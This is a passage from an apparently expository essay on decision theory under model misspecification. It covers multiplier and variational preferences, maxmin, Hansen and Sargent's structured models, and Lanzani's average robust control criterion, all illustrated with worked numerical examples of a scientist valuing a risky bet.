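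They part company when the options change. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, point out that the price corresponding to a fixed entropy limit depends on the plan under consideration, so the two criteria rank plans differently. Keep η at 0.328 and λ at 2, and vary the prize for success:

| Prize in utils | Expected utility | Hard limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
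| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.238 | 0.337 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.192 | 0.347 |

Under the hard limit, the adversary distorts the probabilities as far as the limit allows even when almost nothing is at stake, so the bet is worth 0.119 per util at every size. Under the penalty, the adversary barely changes the probabilities for a small bet, which is worth nearly its expected utility, but moves almost all the probability to failure when the prize is 10. The penalty therefore makes a person less cautious than the hard limit does over small bets and more cautious over large ones.

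The hard limit also puts a kink in the indifference curves where success and failure pay the same. The worst-case success rate drops from 0.881 to 0.119 as the payoff from success rises past the payoff from failure. QuantEcon's online lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* describes this kink. Under multiplier preferences, the curves are smooth there.

Someone with a fixed idea of how wrong a model could be has good reason to prefer the hard limit, because the size of a prize is not evidence about the chemistry. The penalty's main advantage is that it has an explicit formula. It also avoids the need to track how much of the entropy budget remains as events unfold.

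*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) combines a constraint with a penalty. Its constrained multiplier criterion restricts the adversary to a set and penalises his choices within it by relative entropy. In the paper's example, two teams carry out a randomised trial, and the researcher fully trusts only one of them. The trusted team's data must follow the model, while the other team's data may depart from it at a penalty. In the laboratory, a scientist who is sure that the success rate lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and who distrusts the mean model with λ = 2, would value the bet at 0.296. The adversary would lower the success rate to 0.12 if he could, but the constraint stops him at 0.2.

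### A ceiling on the value of a reward

In the last column of the table, raising the prize from 2 utils to 10 adds only 0.01 to the value of the bet. No prize, however large, would take it above 0.347. In general, let the payoff after one outcome y grow without limit while the other payoffs stay fixed. The term exp(−λx(y)) vanishes, and the value approaches

−(1/λ) log Σ_{z≠y} q(z) exp(−λx(z))

which is finite as long as some other outcome has positive probability. When all the other payoffs are zero, the limit is (1/λ) log[1/(1 − q(y))]. This is exactly what it costs the adversary to remove outcome y altogether. Once the prize is large enough he comes close to doing so, and any further increase is a reward for something that he has made almost impossible.

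With λ = 2, the ceiling is 0.347 if the probability of success under the reference model is 0.5, and 0.805 if it is 0.8. Halving λ doubles the ceiling. An employer can therefore raise the ceiling by making success more likely or by earning more trust, which lowers λ, but she cannot exceed it by promising a larger bonus.

Losses, by contrast, can lower the bet's value without limit. If success yields 0 utils and failure yields −10, the bet is worth −9.65, although its expected utility is −5. Under maxmin, larger rewards can raise the bet's value without limit, provided that every probability distribution in the set gives the rewarded outcome at least some fixed positive chance. If the lowest success rate is 0.2, each extra util of reward adds 0.2 utils to the bet's value.

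### Why relative entropy?

The formula for relative entropy is so specific that it looks like a choice of convenience, and Maccheroni and colleagues suspected it was. They compared it to the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard form in economics used because it is easy to work with, and doubted that any meaningful axiom would single out relative entropy among variational preferences.

Strzalecki found that a variational preference is a multiplier preference if and only if it satisfies three of Savage's axioms. The main one is the sure-thing principle, applied to the payoffs in different states. The second requires that if a person would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, they would make the same choice for any other prize. The third is a technical condition ensuring that the states can be divided into events too small to overturn a strict preference.

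In outline, Savage's axioms make the value of an option a sum over states, E_q[φ(x)], for some increasing function φ. Weak certainty-independence requires that adding k utils to every payoff adds k to the sure equivalent. Only linear and exponential functions have this property, and uncertainty aversion excludes the convex exponentials. That leaves φ(x) = x, which is expected utility, and φ(x) = −exp(−λx), which is the multiplier criterion. Relative entropy appears because it is the penalty that corresponds to an exponential φ, not because any axiom involves a distance between probability distributions.

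The sure-thing principle is also the axiom that people violate when they bet on Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. If the states are the three colours, a multiplier preference cannot reproduce their choices for any λ. It can if the states are the possible compositions of the urn and the person trusts the colour probabilities given each composition. Suppose that the person considers only two compositions, 60 black balls or none, and gives each a weight of one half. With λ = 2 and a prize of 1 util, a bet on red is worth 0.333 and a bet on black 0.230, while a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 0.667 and one on "red or yellow" 0.563. The person therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as people usually do. The criterion's predictions therefore depend on whether the person doubts the weights on the compositions or the probabilities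 of the colours.

### Distrust or aversion to risk?

Ranking options by the explicit formula, −(1/λ) log E_q[exp(−λu)], is the same as ranking them by E_q[−exp(−λu)]. A multiplier agent choosing among bets on outcomes alone therefore behaves exactly like an expected-utility agent who trusts q completely and has the more concave utility function −exp(−λu).

Strzalecki illustrates this with two people. One has the utility function −exp(−z) for z units of money and no doubts about his model. The other values money linearly and has λ = 1. They make the same choices among all bets whose payoffs depend only on the uncertain outcome, so an observer cannot tell them apart from those choices. More generally, any expected-utility agent whose utility is bounded above can be redescribed as a multiplier agent, and λ can be any positive number.

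A bet with known odds can tell them apart. Suppose each person is offered a bet that pays 1 for naming the colour of a ball drawn from Ellsberg's Urn II, which holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the same bet on Urn I, whose composition is unknown. The first person values both bets at 0.38. The second values the bet on Urn II at 0.5 and the bet on Urn I at 0.38. Strzalecki proposes measuring λ by using the known urn to find the curvature of u and the gap between the urns to find the distrust. For example, a person who values money linearly and would pay 0.4 for the bet on Urn I has a λ of about 0.82. The method also works without objective odds, as long as there are two sources of uncertainty and the person trusts his probabilities for one more than for the other.

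This matters for contracts because a wage that depends only on the outcome is a bet on outcomes. Suppose the scientist's utility is the logarithm of his wage w and λ = 2. Since −exp(−2 log w) = −1/w², he chooses among pay scales for the project just as he would if he fully trusted the forecast and his relative risk aversion were 3 instead of 1. If he demands more pay for bearing the risk of failure, we cannot tell from the pay scale whether he doubts the forecast or dislikes the risk. The distinction affects the remedy, because better evidence for the forecast could reduce his doubts, and so lower the wage bill, but it would not change his taste for risk.

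A theorem about a multiplier agent with one reference model for each action may therefore restate a familiar theorem about risk aversion. Attributing the result to distrust requires a comparison that risk aversion cannot reproduce, such as how the same agent responds to pay that depends on a lottery with known odds. The equivalence also requires the same λ for every action. In the laboratory, nobody disputes the success rate of 0.25 from coasting, so the scientist might apply λ = 2 to serious work and no distrust to coasting. No single utility function of the wage would then reproduce both valuations.

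## When every model may be wrong

The multiplier criterion starts from one reference model, so a person with several forecasts has to merge them before using it. In the laboratory, the scientist had to replace the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 with their mean of 0.5 and then doubt the mean. The criterion treated each original forecast as an error with a penalty of 0.096 utils, although they are the only success rates anyone has proposed. A more recent criterion keeps the forecasts as they are and lets the scientist doubt all of them.

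### Structured and unstructured models

Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, build the decision maker's set of probabilities in two steps. He first lists structured models, which have few parameters and which he chose for reasons he can state. He then adds unstructured models, which only have to be statistically close to a structured model, as measured by relative entropy. "Structured" does not mean "structural", the term econometricians use to distinguish a model from an atheoretical one.

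Aydogan and colleagues give the example of a policymaker with several climate models, each of which is a probability distribution over the long-run response of temperature to carbon dioxide emissions. Every model has some physics behind it. A distribution that puts slightly more probability on extreme warming, with no mechanism to explain why, is unstructured. She has no reason to believe it, but she can use it to see how badly a policy would do if the climate models were slightly wrong.

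In their earlier work, Hansen and Sargent used a single baseline model and treated every rival as a distortion of it, however good the reasons for the rival. The newer approach separates misspecification from ambiguity, which here means uncertainty about what weights to put on the structured models.

### The criterion

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, which appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, provides axioms for a criterion of this kind:

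V(f) = min_p { E_p[u(f)] + min_{q∈Q} c(p, q) }

The imagined adversary may choose any distribution p. The penalty c(p, q) measures how far p is from the structured model q, and it is zero only if the two are the same. Because of the inner minimum, only the distance to the nearest structured model counts, so the penalty is zero for any model on the list and positive for any other distribution.

Hansen and Sargent had proposed the version in which c is (1/λ) times relative entropy. For the bet on success with λ = 2, the adversary's options include these:

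| Distorted chance of success | Nearest structured model | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | both equally near | 0.112 | 0.612 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.118 |
| 0.033 | 0.2 | 0.062 | 0.095 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The adversary does best by lowering the chance of success to about 0.033, and the bet is worth 0.095. The mean model now carries a penalty, because nobody has proposed a success rate of 0.5. With these numbers, its penalty happens to equal the penalty for certain failure.

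There is a quicker way to get the answer. Both operations are minimisations, so their order does not matter, and one can first find the worst distortion of each structured model and then take the worst result:

V(f) = min_{q∈Q} { −(1/λ) log E_q[exp(−λu(f))] }

This is the lowest multiplier value over the list. Under the optimistic model the expectation is 0.8 × e⁻² + 0.2 = 0.308, which gives a multiplier value of 0.588. Under the pessimistic model it is 0.2 × e⁻² + 0.8 = 0.827, which gives 0.095. The calculation uses only the structured models, so it doesn't require a search through the unstructured ones.

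Maxmin over the same two models, which reflects doubt about the weights alone, gives 0.2. Doubting the models as well lowers this value by a little more than half. The bet is worth 0.164 with λ = 0.5 and only 0.022 with λ = 10. As λ falls to zero, the value returns to 0.2.

Hansen and Sargent recommend checking whether the worst case behind a cautious decision is believable, as the statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1952. Here the scientist guards against a true rate of 0.033, when the nearest forecast is 0.2. Ten trials at the lower rate would yield expected odds of about 3.5 to one against the forecast, so he could easily miss an error of this size. When he applied the same λ to the mean model, he guarded against a rate of 0.12 when the forecast was 0.5, and the expected odds against that forecast were 27 to one. The same degree of distrust therefore implies a more believable error when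 the list includes the pessimistic forecast, because the adversary can start from 0.2.

### A ranking one can defend and a ranking one acts on

The axioms concern two rankings of the options, an arrangement that Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler introduced in 2010. The "mental" ranking contains the comparisons the decision maker could defend to others, and it may leave some pairs of options unranked. The "behavioural" ranking governs what he does, and it has to be complete because he must choose something.

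Suppose the scientist can have the bet on success or a sure 0.3 utils. The bet is worth 0.588 if he takes the optimistic model as his reference and allows for errors in it, and 0.095 if he does the same with the pessimistic model. He should take the bet in the first case and the sure amount in the second. Since he cannot defend either choice against someone who prefers the other model, his mental ranking does not rank the two options. In Bewley's theory, which has no fear of misspecification, the mental ranking would not rank the bet against any sure amount between 0.2 and 0.8. Doubt about the models lowers both ends of this range, to 0.095 and 0.588.

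Two axioms connect the rankings. Consistency requires him to act on any comparison he can defend, so he takes the bet over a sure 0.09. Caution requires him to take a sure amount unless he can defend the uncertain option against it, so he chooses a sure 0.3 over the bet. Together they imply that the bet is worth exactly 0.095 to him, because that is the largest sure amount against which he can defend it.

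The decision maker expresses his doubts about the models through his mental ranking. If the list has only one model, this ranking must be complete but need only satisfy weak certainty-independence. Someone with a single forecast he does not trust therefore has ordinary variational preferences.

### Tying the rankings to the list

Two coherence axioms supply the link between preferences and forecasts that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory lacks.

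Objective coherence requires the mental ranking to treat options as equally good if they pay the same with probability one under every structured model. If both forecasts rule out an explosion, for example, the scientist doesn't care whether a clause would pay him extra or ruin him after one. However much he distrusts the forecasts, he trusts them about what cannot happen. This is a serious restriction for a theory about models that may all be wrong, because a model can be wrong by leaving out an outcome that later occurs. The paper notes that the criterion keeps the same form without this axiom, but the penalty may then be finite for distributions that the models rule out.

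Subjective coherence identifies the distributions that the decision maker takes seriously. The axiom requires that he never value an option above its expected utility under a distribution p if p is a structured model or a mixture of structured models. For any other p, he must value at least one option above its expected utility under p.

A success rate of 0.1 fails the test. The scientist values the bet that pays 1 util at 0.095, slightly less than its expected utility of 0.1 at that rate. But he values a bet that pays only 0.1 utils at 0.018, which is more than its expected utility of 0.01, so the rate of 0.1 counts as unstructured. A rate of 0.2 passes, because the small bet then has an expected utility of 0.02 and no other option is worth more to him than its expected utility at that rate. The mean model also passes, because it is a mixture. The paper gives mixtures this special status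 because some of the reasons for the models they combine also support the mixture.

The remaining axioms compare what the same person would do with different lists of models. If he can defend f over g with a given list, he can still do so after removing some models from it. If he can defend f over g with each model alone, he can also do so with the whole list. There is also a technical continuity condition.

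### The representation theorem

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* shows that these axioms hold if and only if there is a utility function u and a penalty c(p, q) that represent both rankings for every list Q. The mental ranking puts f above g when

min_p { E_p[u(f)] + c(p, q) } ≥ min_p { E_p[u(g)] + c(p, q) } for every q in Q

and the behavioural ranking uses the lowest of these values, which is the criterion above. Once u is fixed, c is unique.

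The argument starts with lists that contain a single model q. On such a list, the mental ranking is a variational preference, so each p has a penalty relative to q. Coherence implies that this penalty is zero at q and positive everywhere else. The axioms about changing lists then imply that the decision maker can defend f over g on a longer list exactly when he can do so for each model on it. Consistency implies that the behavioural value is an increasing function of the values under the separate models, and caution implies that this function is the minimum.

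The 2021 draft of *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* notes that the criterion is a special case of variational preferences, so the older theory can also describe any choices the scientist makes with one fixed list. The new theory adds restrictions when the list changes. If the employer withdraws the pessimistic forecast, the value of the bet must rise from 0.095 to 0.588, since λ stays the same. If she adds a forecast of 0.5, the value must stay at 0.095. Variational preferences alone would allow any penalty after each change.

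### Maxmin as trust in the models

A person trusts a list of models, or is neutral towards misspecification, if he finds f at least as good as g whenever f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every structured model.

The scientist fails this test. The bet on success has an expected utility of at least 0.2 under both models, which is better than a sure 0.15 utils. But he values the bet at 0.095 and takes the sure amount, because he suspects that both models overstate the chance of success.

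His distrust is also limited in another way. If every model assigns one event at least as high a probability as a second, and the penalty is relative entropy, he never prefers to bet on the second for the same prize. So he accepts any ranking of events by likelihood that all the models share, and doubts only how likely the events are.

Among the preferences that satisfy the axioms, those that are neutral towards misspecification are exactly the maxmin preferences over Q. Certainty-independence has the same effect. If either the mental or the behavioural ranking satisfies it, the criterion becomes

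V(f) = min_{q∈Q} E_q[u(f)]

As with any variational preference, certainty-independence forces every penalty to be zero or infinite. Coherence allows a zero penalty only for the structured models and their mixtures, so every other distribution has an infinite penalty and the adversary can never use it.

This changes how one should read Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory when the set of priors is a list of forecasts. A person who follows maxmin is as suspicious as possible of the weights on those forecasts, but still treats the lowest forecast as a guaranteed floor.

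In an appendix, the paper derives the relative-entropy version from a single ranking, which gives a neat way to sort the criteria. Certainty-independence removes the fear of misspecification, while a separate axiom of ambiguity neutrality reduces the list to one model. Applied to the bet with λ = 2, the four combinations are:

| | Trusts the models | Doubts the models |
|---|---|---|
| One model (0.5) | expected utility: 0.5 | multiplier: 0.283 |
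| Two models (0.2 and 0.8) | maxmin: 0.2 | worst multiplier value: 0.095 |

### Why not use a larger set of priors?

A defender of multiple priors could object that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory does not require the set of priors to equal the list of forecasts. If the scientist fears that the forecasts are too high, he can include every success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 and apply maxmin to that set. The bet is then worth 0.1, certainty-independence holds, and he has protected himself against errors in both models.

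The reply relies on the Waldean reading, in which Q is given and contains only the forecasts that someone has reasons for. If the scientist has reasons to take 0.1 seriously, it belongs in Q, and he is a maxmin decision maker who trusts a longer list of forecasts but still ignores a rate of 0.09. If he has no such reasons, he is giving an unsupported number the same standing as the laboratory's forecasts, which violates subjective coherence.

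This answers the objection within the theory, but it relies on coherence, which other work on misspecification does not assume. Andrews and colleagues require only that the model's own distribution be at least as plausible as any other, so other distributions may also have zero penalty. Certainty-independence then gives maxmin over a set that can be much larger than the model. Statisticians have long used such criteria, including Peter Huber's contamination neighbourhoods of 1964, because they worried that their models were wrong, so it would be odd to call them neutral towards misspecification.

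The theorem is better read as a result about degrees of doubt. A person who satisfies certainty-independence can guard against unstructured models, but only by treating some of them as no less plausible than the structured ones. In the trial with one trusted and one distrusted team, Andrews and colleagues observe that a hard constraint of this sort treats two possibilities as equally plausible: that the distrusted team followed the protocol and that it made up all its data. Most researchers would want to treat the second possibility as less plausible than the first, which requires a penalty.

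Hansen and Sargent have a different argument against enlarging the set, which applies when evidence arrives over time. Maxmin keeps later choices consistent with earlier plans if the set of priors is rectangular, meaning that it includes every combination of the distributions it allows for each period. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 how to make a set rectangular by adding the missing combinations.

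With a limit on relative entropy, making the set rectangular adds far too many models. Suppose the forecast is a success rate of 0.8 in each of ten trials, and the adversary may distort it as long as the total relative entropy is at most 0.223. This is just enough to lower the rate to 0.5 in one trial if he leaves the other nine alone. Since he can pick any trial, the rectangular set must include a rate of 0.5 in all ten, which has a total relative entropy of 2.23, ten times the original limit. In continuous time, Hansen and Sargent find that the added models need to meet only very weak conditions on which events are possible, so the worst case loses any connection with the forecasts. They instead use a penalty that accumulates over time, which keeps choices consistent without enlarging the set.

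### Do people dislike misspecification?

The theory takes Q as given, so a test needs subjects whose list of models the experimenter controls. Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023) controlled the list with their decks of cards, and they describe the result as the first empirical evidence on the role of misspecification in decisions. The students gave up 5.3 per cent of the expected payoff to avoid the possibility that the deck had neither of the listed compositions, in addition to what they gave up to avoid ambiguity.

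Someone who applied maxmin to the two listed compositions would have paid nothing extra for this. The average student therefore did not trust the list completely. An earlier version of the study (2018) places misspecification between uncertainty about the listed models and the ambiguity of Ellsberg's urns. This is plausible, because people still know more with a list that may be incomplete than with no list.

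The premium could also arise without a penalty, however. The students knew that the listed compositions had at least a 50 per cent chance of being right. This information defines a larger set of priors, which assign up to half of the probability to unlisted compositions, and maxmin over that set also predicts a premium. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by varying the prize. With a penalty, the share of the expected payoff that people would give up grows with the stakes in utils, whereas with a fixed set it stays the same. The experimenter would also have to measure the curvature of utility, because it affects how the share changes with the prize in euros.

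It is also unclear how closely a deck of cards resembles a scientific forecast. The students doubted the list because the experimenter had told them it might be incomplete, whereas the scientist doubts his employer's forecasts because he knows they simplify the chemistry. Nobody can tell him how often such simplifications fail.

### Separating the two attitudes

Under the 2025 criterion, two people with the same utility function can differ in their aversion to misspecification but not in their attitude to ambiguity, because caution makes both of them use the worst model. One is more averse to misspecification than the other exactly when he is more averse to uncertainty in general, which means that his penalty c is lower.

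*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* also considers decision makers who are not assumed to be cautious. The decision maker still calculates a value for each structured model, allowing for errors in that model. He can then combine these values by any rule J that never falls when one of them rises and that returns their common value when they are all equal. The penalty c now reflects only his fear of misspecification, while J reflects his attitude to ambiguity.

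Formenti uses this version to study games that people play repeatedly with changing opponents. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player chooses a best action given beliefs that his own experience does not contradict. Formenti's players suspect that their models are wrong. In previous work, players either were averse to ambiguity but trusted their list of beliefs, or had wrong models without suspecting it.

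In one of his examples, a player chooses between a risky action, which pays 1 if the opponent plays left and 0 if she plays right, and a safe action, which always pays ½. The opponent wants to play left against the risky action and right against the safe one. In one Nash equilibrium, half of the people in each role choose each action. Everyone sees what the opponents do, so the player correctly believes that left has probability ½. His two actions therefore have the same expected utility.

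Now let him doubt that belief, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the distorted probability and 0.5. The risky action is worth

min_p { p + (p − 0.5)² } = 0.25

where the minimum is at p = 0. The safe action is still worth 0.5, so nobody in his position would take the risky one, and the equilibrium disappears. Relative entropy with λ = 2 would give the same verdict, because the risky action is the familiar bet with one model at 0.5 and is worth 0.283. Ambiguity plays no part in this, since the player has only one belief and it is true. In the earlier theories, a player with a single correct belief has nothing to be averse to, and every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming.

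Greater aversion can also remove an equilibrium in which nobody mixes. Suppose that everyone takes the risky action and every opponent plays left. With the squared penalty, the risky action is worth 0.75 and the player keeps to it. If greater aversion reduces the penalty to 0.4 times its size, the risky action is worth 0.4 and the player switches to the safe one. This second example would fail under relative entropy, because the player is certain of left and the adversary cannot give any probability to an event that the player considers impossible.

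With ambiguity alone, greater aversion tends to have the opposite effect. A player who observes his payoffs learns the expected payoff of the action he takes, but he may learn little about the others. The more he dislikes ambiguity, the more reason he has to keep taking that action. Fear of misspecification can make him doubt the familiar action as well. Formenti recovers the older result by ruling out distortions that a player's feedback would contradict, but he acknowledges that such players behave as if they no longer feared misspecification.

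Andrews and colleagues separate the two attitudes in estimation. For each possible value of an unknown quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment, they describe how a researcher would rank estimators if she knew that value but doubted the model's account of how the data arise. This conditional ranking reflects only her fear of misspecification. Her overall ranking then judges each estimator by its worst case over the possible values.

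This makes sense only if the unknown quantity has a meaning even when the model is false. The average effect of a treatment does, but a parameter in an assumed utility function may not. The laboratory's forecasts meet this condition if "hard" and "easy" describe real kinds of project, since a project can then be hard even if the success rate for hard projects is not 0.2.

A researcher who fears that her model is wrong, but has no view about which parts, may still do best to estimate it by maximum likelihood, the standard method for someone who trusts the model. Andrews and colleagues find that this is optimal in large samples when she aims to minimise squared error. Her doubts raise the loss she should prepare for, but they do not change her choice of estimator. Economists often respond to such doubts by specifying a full model but estimating it from only some of its implications. By this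 criterion, that practice is suboptimal unless the economist is extremely averse to misspecification.

The scientist's doubts affect his choices, since he takes a sure 0.15 utils over the bet. But the worst-case rule makes him do so even when the records give the pessimistic model a weight of only 0.01. He accepts those records, so the caution axiom is wrong for him. If he drops it, he can keep his doubts about each forecast and choose a rule J that uses the weights, such as a weighted average.

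## Trusting the weights while doubting each model

The simplest rule that uses the weights is a plain average. The scientist takes each structured model in turn as his reference, computes the multiplier value of the option, and averages the results with the weights:

V(x) = Σ_q µ(q) min_p { E_p[x] + (1/λ) KL(p‖q) }

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, calls this the average robust control criterion, or ARC. Since the inner minimum has an explicit solution, the criterion becomes

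V(x) = −(1/λ) Σ_q µ(q) log E_q[exp(−λx)]

With λ = 2, the bet on success has a multiplier value of 0.588 under the optimistic model and 0.095 under the pessimistic one, which ARC averages to 0.342 when the weights are even. If the weight on the pessimistic model, based on the records, is only 0.01, the ARC value rises to 0.583, while the value under the worst-case rule stays at 0.095. ARC approaches expected utility under the mean model as λ falls to zero, and the lowest payoff as λ grows, provided that every outcome has positive probability under every model.

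One of Lanzani's examples is a central bank with two models of the economy. In one, monetary policy affects unemployment, and in the other, inflation has no systematic effect on unemployment. The bank may be confident about which model is the better guide without believing that either is exact.

### One adversary under different restrictions

Averaging the multiplier values is one of several ways to combine weights on the models with doubt about each model. ARC and its main alternatives all come from a single minimisation problem and differ only in what the imagined adversary may change.

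Let the adversary choose a joint distribution over pairs of a model and an outcome. Under the original description, the pair (q, y) has probability µ(q)q(y). Write the adversary's choice as ν(q)p_q(y), where ν is a new set of weights and p_q is a distorted version of the model q. He pays (1/λ) times the relative entropy of his joint distribution from the original one. The logarithm inside that relative entropy splits into two parts:

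log[ν(q)p_q(y) / µ(q)q(y)] = log[ν(q)/µ(q)] + log[p_q(y)/q(y)]

Averaging both sides under the adversary's distribution gives the chain rule for relative entropy:

KL(joint) = KL(ν‖µ) + Σ_q ν(q) KL(p_q‖q)

One term measures how far he has moved the weights and the other how far he has moved the models. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, start from the same decomposition. The adversary's problem is then to minimise

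Σ_q ν(q) { E_{p_q}[x] + (1/λ) KL(p_q‖q) } + (1/λ) KL(ν‖µ)

Suppose first that he may change everything. He distorts each model as damagingly as he can, which leaves its multiplier value m(q). He then shifts weight towards the models with low m(q). This is the multiplier problem again, with models in the place of outcomes, so the result is

−(1/λ) log Σ_q µ(q) exp(−λm(q))

But exp(−λm(q)) equals E_q[exp(−λx)], and averaging this over the models gives the expectation under the mean model q̄. The value is therefore −(1/λ) log E_q̄[exp(−λx)], the multiplier value at q̄, which is 0.283 for the bet.

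If the adversary must leave the weights alone, ν equals µ, the last term of his problem is zero, and the rest is ARC. If he must leave the models alone, each p_q equals q and the value is

−(1/λ) log Σ_q µ(q) exp(−λE_q[x])

This is a case of the smooth ambiguity criterion, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005. Their decision maker computes expected utility under each model, applies an increasing function φ to each result, averages these values using the weights, and applies the inverse of φ to convert the average back into utils. If φ is concave, she dislikes variation in expected utility across the models. Here φ(t) = −exp(−λt), so her dislike of that variation does not change when every payoff rises by the same amount. The bet is worth 0.415 to her.

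The table lists the six ways of valuing the bet when λ = 2. The third and fourth columns describe the adversary's choice.

| Criterion | What the adversary may change | Weight on the pessimistic model | Overall chance of success | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Smooth ambiguity | weights, at a penalty | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.415 |
| ARC | each model, at a penalty | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.342 |
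| Multiplier at the mean model | weights and models, at a penalty | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.283 |
| Maxmin | weights, freely | 1 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Worst multiplier value | weights freely, models at a penalty | 1 | 0.03 | 0.095 |

A person who doubts the mean model thus behaves as if the pessimistic model had a weight of 0.73, although the weights do not appear separately in the multiplier formula. The adversary aims only to make failure more likely, but failures come mostly from the pessimistic model, so that model's weight rises too. Hansen and Miao point out that he leaves the inference from outcomes to models unchanged. After a success, the optimistic model has a weight of 0.8 under both his distribution and the original one. Of his penalty of 0.164 utils, 0.054 comes from changing the weights and 0.110 from changing the models.

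ARC rules out the change in the weights. The scientist accepts that the project is as likely to be hard as easy, so the bet is worth 0.059 utils more to him than if he doubted the mean model.

ARC and the smooth criterion both restrict the adversary, which can only raise the minimum, so neither can fall below the multiplier value at the mean model. Neither can exceed expected utility. Which of the two is higher depends on the models. If the only forecast is 0.5, the smooth value is 0.5 and the ARC value is 0.283. If the forecasts are certain failure and certain success, with even weights, the smooth value is 0.283 and the ARC value is 0.5, because distorting a certain forecast carries an infinite penalty.

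### Two meanings of trusting the aggregate

Suppose instead that the adversary may change both the weights and the models, as long as the overall distribution of outcomes remains the mean model. He then cannot alter the expected payoff of anything that depends only on the outcome, so he changes nothing and the bet is worth 0.5 whatever λ is.

Doubt still matters only for payoffs that depend on the kind of project as well as on success. A bonus of 1 util for succeeding with a hard project has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The adversary must keep the overall success rate at 0.5, but he can make fewer of the successes come from hard projects, which lowers the value of the bonus to 0.047.

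Trusting the laboratory's records can therefore mean trusting the weights or trusting the mean model. Someone who accepts a record that half of all projects were hard trusts the weights and values the bet at 0.342. Someone who accepts a record that half of all projects succeeded, and thinks this rate applies to the new project, trusts the mean model and values the bet at 0.5. A person can hold either belief without the other. The scientist accepts the proportion of hard projects, but the overall success rate comes from compounds that people had made before, so he has no reason to apply it to a new one.

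### Separate degrees of distrust

Hansen and Sargent separated the two doubts in 2007, in work on decision makers who cannot observe part of the state of the economy. They used two operators, each with its own penalty. The first replaces expected utility, given the hidden state, with its multiplier value. The second makes the same kind of adjustment for doubt about the probabilities of the hidden states. Lanzani presents ARC as following that work.

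Let λ remain the degree of distrust of the models and let λ_µ be the degree of distrust of the weights. The value of an option is then

V(x) = −(1/λ_µ) log Σ_q µ(q) exp(−λ_µ m(q))

The later part of *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* studies this criterion and its limits, which are ARC as λ_µ falls to zero and the worst multiplier value as λ_µ grows. With λ = 2, the bet is worth 0.342 when λ_µ is 0, 0.326 at 0.5, 0.283 at 2, and 0.164 at 10.

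When λ_µ = λ, the criterion is again the multiplier value at the mean model, a preference Gary Chamberlain suggested in 2020. Hansen and Sargent contrast his focus on the mean model with their own approach, which separates the two doubts. A scientist who must use one λ for both doubts cannot express trust in the records while doubting the chemistry.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* describes a robust Bayesian criterion that allows any penalty on changes to the weights, not just relative entropy. For example, if the adversary can set the weight on the optimistic model anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 without penalty, and the penalty for distorting the models is unchanged, the bet is worth 0.292.

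Hansen and Miao give a reason for the opposite restriction, in which the adversary changes only the weights. If a model is wrong, the right one may be elsewhere in the set, so doubt about the weights already covers many kinds of error. This is convincing if the set contains every success rate from 0 to 1, but not if it contains only the two forecasts, because then no change in the weights takes the chance of success below 0.2. A recent example of doubt about only the weights is Melo's *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), which studies people who pay for information before choosing and who fear that their prior over the possible states is wrong.

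The two kinds of doubt also behave differently when a person makes decisions at short intervals. If an investor reassesses an investment every day instead of once a year, the variance of the shocks between decisions is proportional to the length of the day. The deduction for doubt about the models is too, so the daily deductions add up to roughly the yearly one. The difference between the models' average growth over a day is also proportional to the length of the day, but the deduction for doubt about the weights depends on the square of that difference. Hansen and Miao show that with a fixed penalty, the yearly total of this deduction vanishes as the intervals shrink. To preserve it, they make the penalty for changing the weights proportional to the length of the interval. A value of λ_µ estimated from yearly decisions therefore does not apply to daily ones.

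*Misspecification Averse Preferences* (Maselli, 2025) provides axioms for a wide class of criteria in which an aggregator combines the values under the separate models, and attitudes to misspecification and ambiguity are independent. One person is more averse to misspecification than another if and only if her penalties on distortions are lower for every model, whatever the two aggregators are. She is more averse to ambiguity if and only if her aggregator always gives a lower value, whatever the penalties are. ARC is the case in which the aggregator is a plain average, and the worst-case rule is the most cautious case. The class also includes someone who doubts both forecasts but is hopeful about which one fits better, and who values the bet at up to 0.588.

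Maselli applies the worst-case version to a monopolist who must post a price without knowing the distribution of buyers' valuations. Ball and Kattwinkel found in 2024 that if the monopolist uses maxmin and trusts her set of distributions, an arbitrarily small change in the set can reduce the guaranteed profit from her best price to zero. So even extreme caution about which distribution is right doesn't protect her if all of them are slightly wrong. If she has some concern for misspecification, she still has a guaranteed profit after small changes to the set.

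### Lanzani's axioms for ARC

To derive ARC from choices, Lanzani describes each state of the world as an outcome together with the probability distribution that generates it. A person can therefore bet on the outcome, the distribution, or both. Lanzani assumes that the person's preferences are variational and adds four conditions.

Two of the axioms apply the sure-thing principle in a limited way. One applies it to bets on which model is right, along with Savage's requirement that the size of the prize should not affect which event a person would rather bet on. The other applies it to bets on the outcome once the decision maker has learned the model. She may violate the principle when a payoff depends on both the model and the outcome. Within each model, combining variational preferences with the sure-thing principle leads to the multiplier criterion, much as in Strzalecki's theorem.

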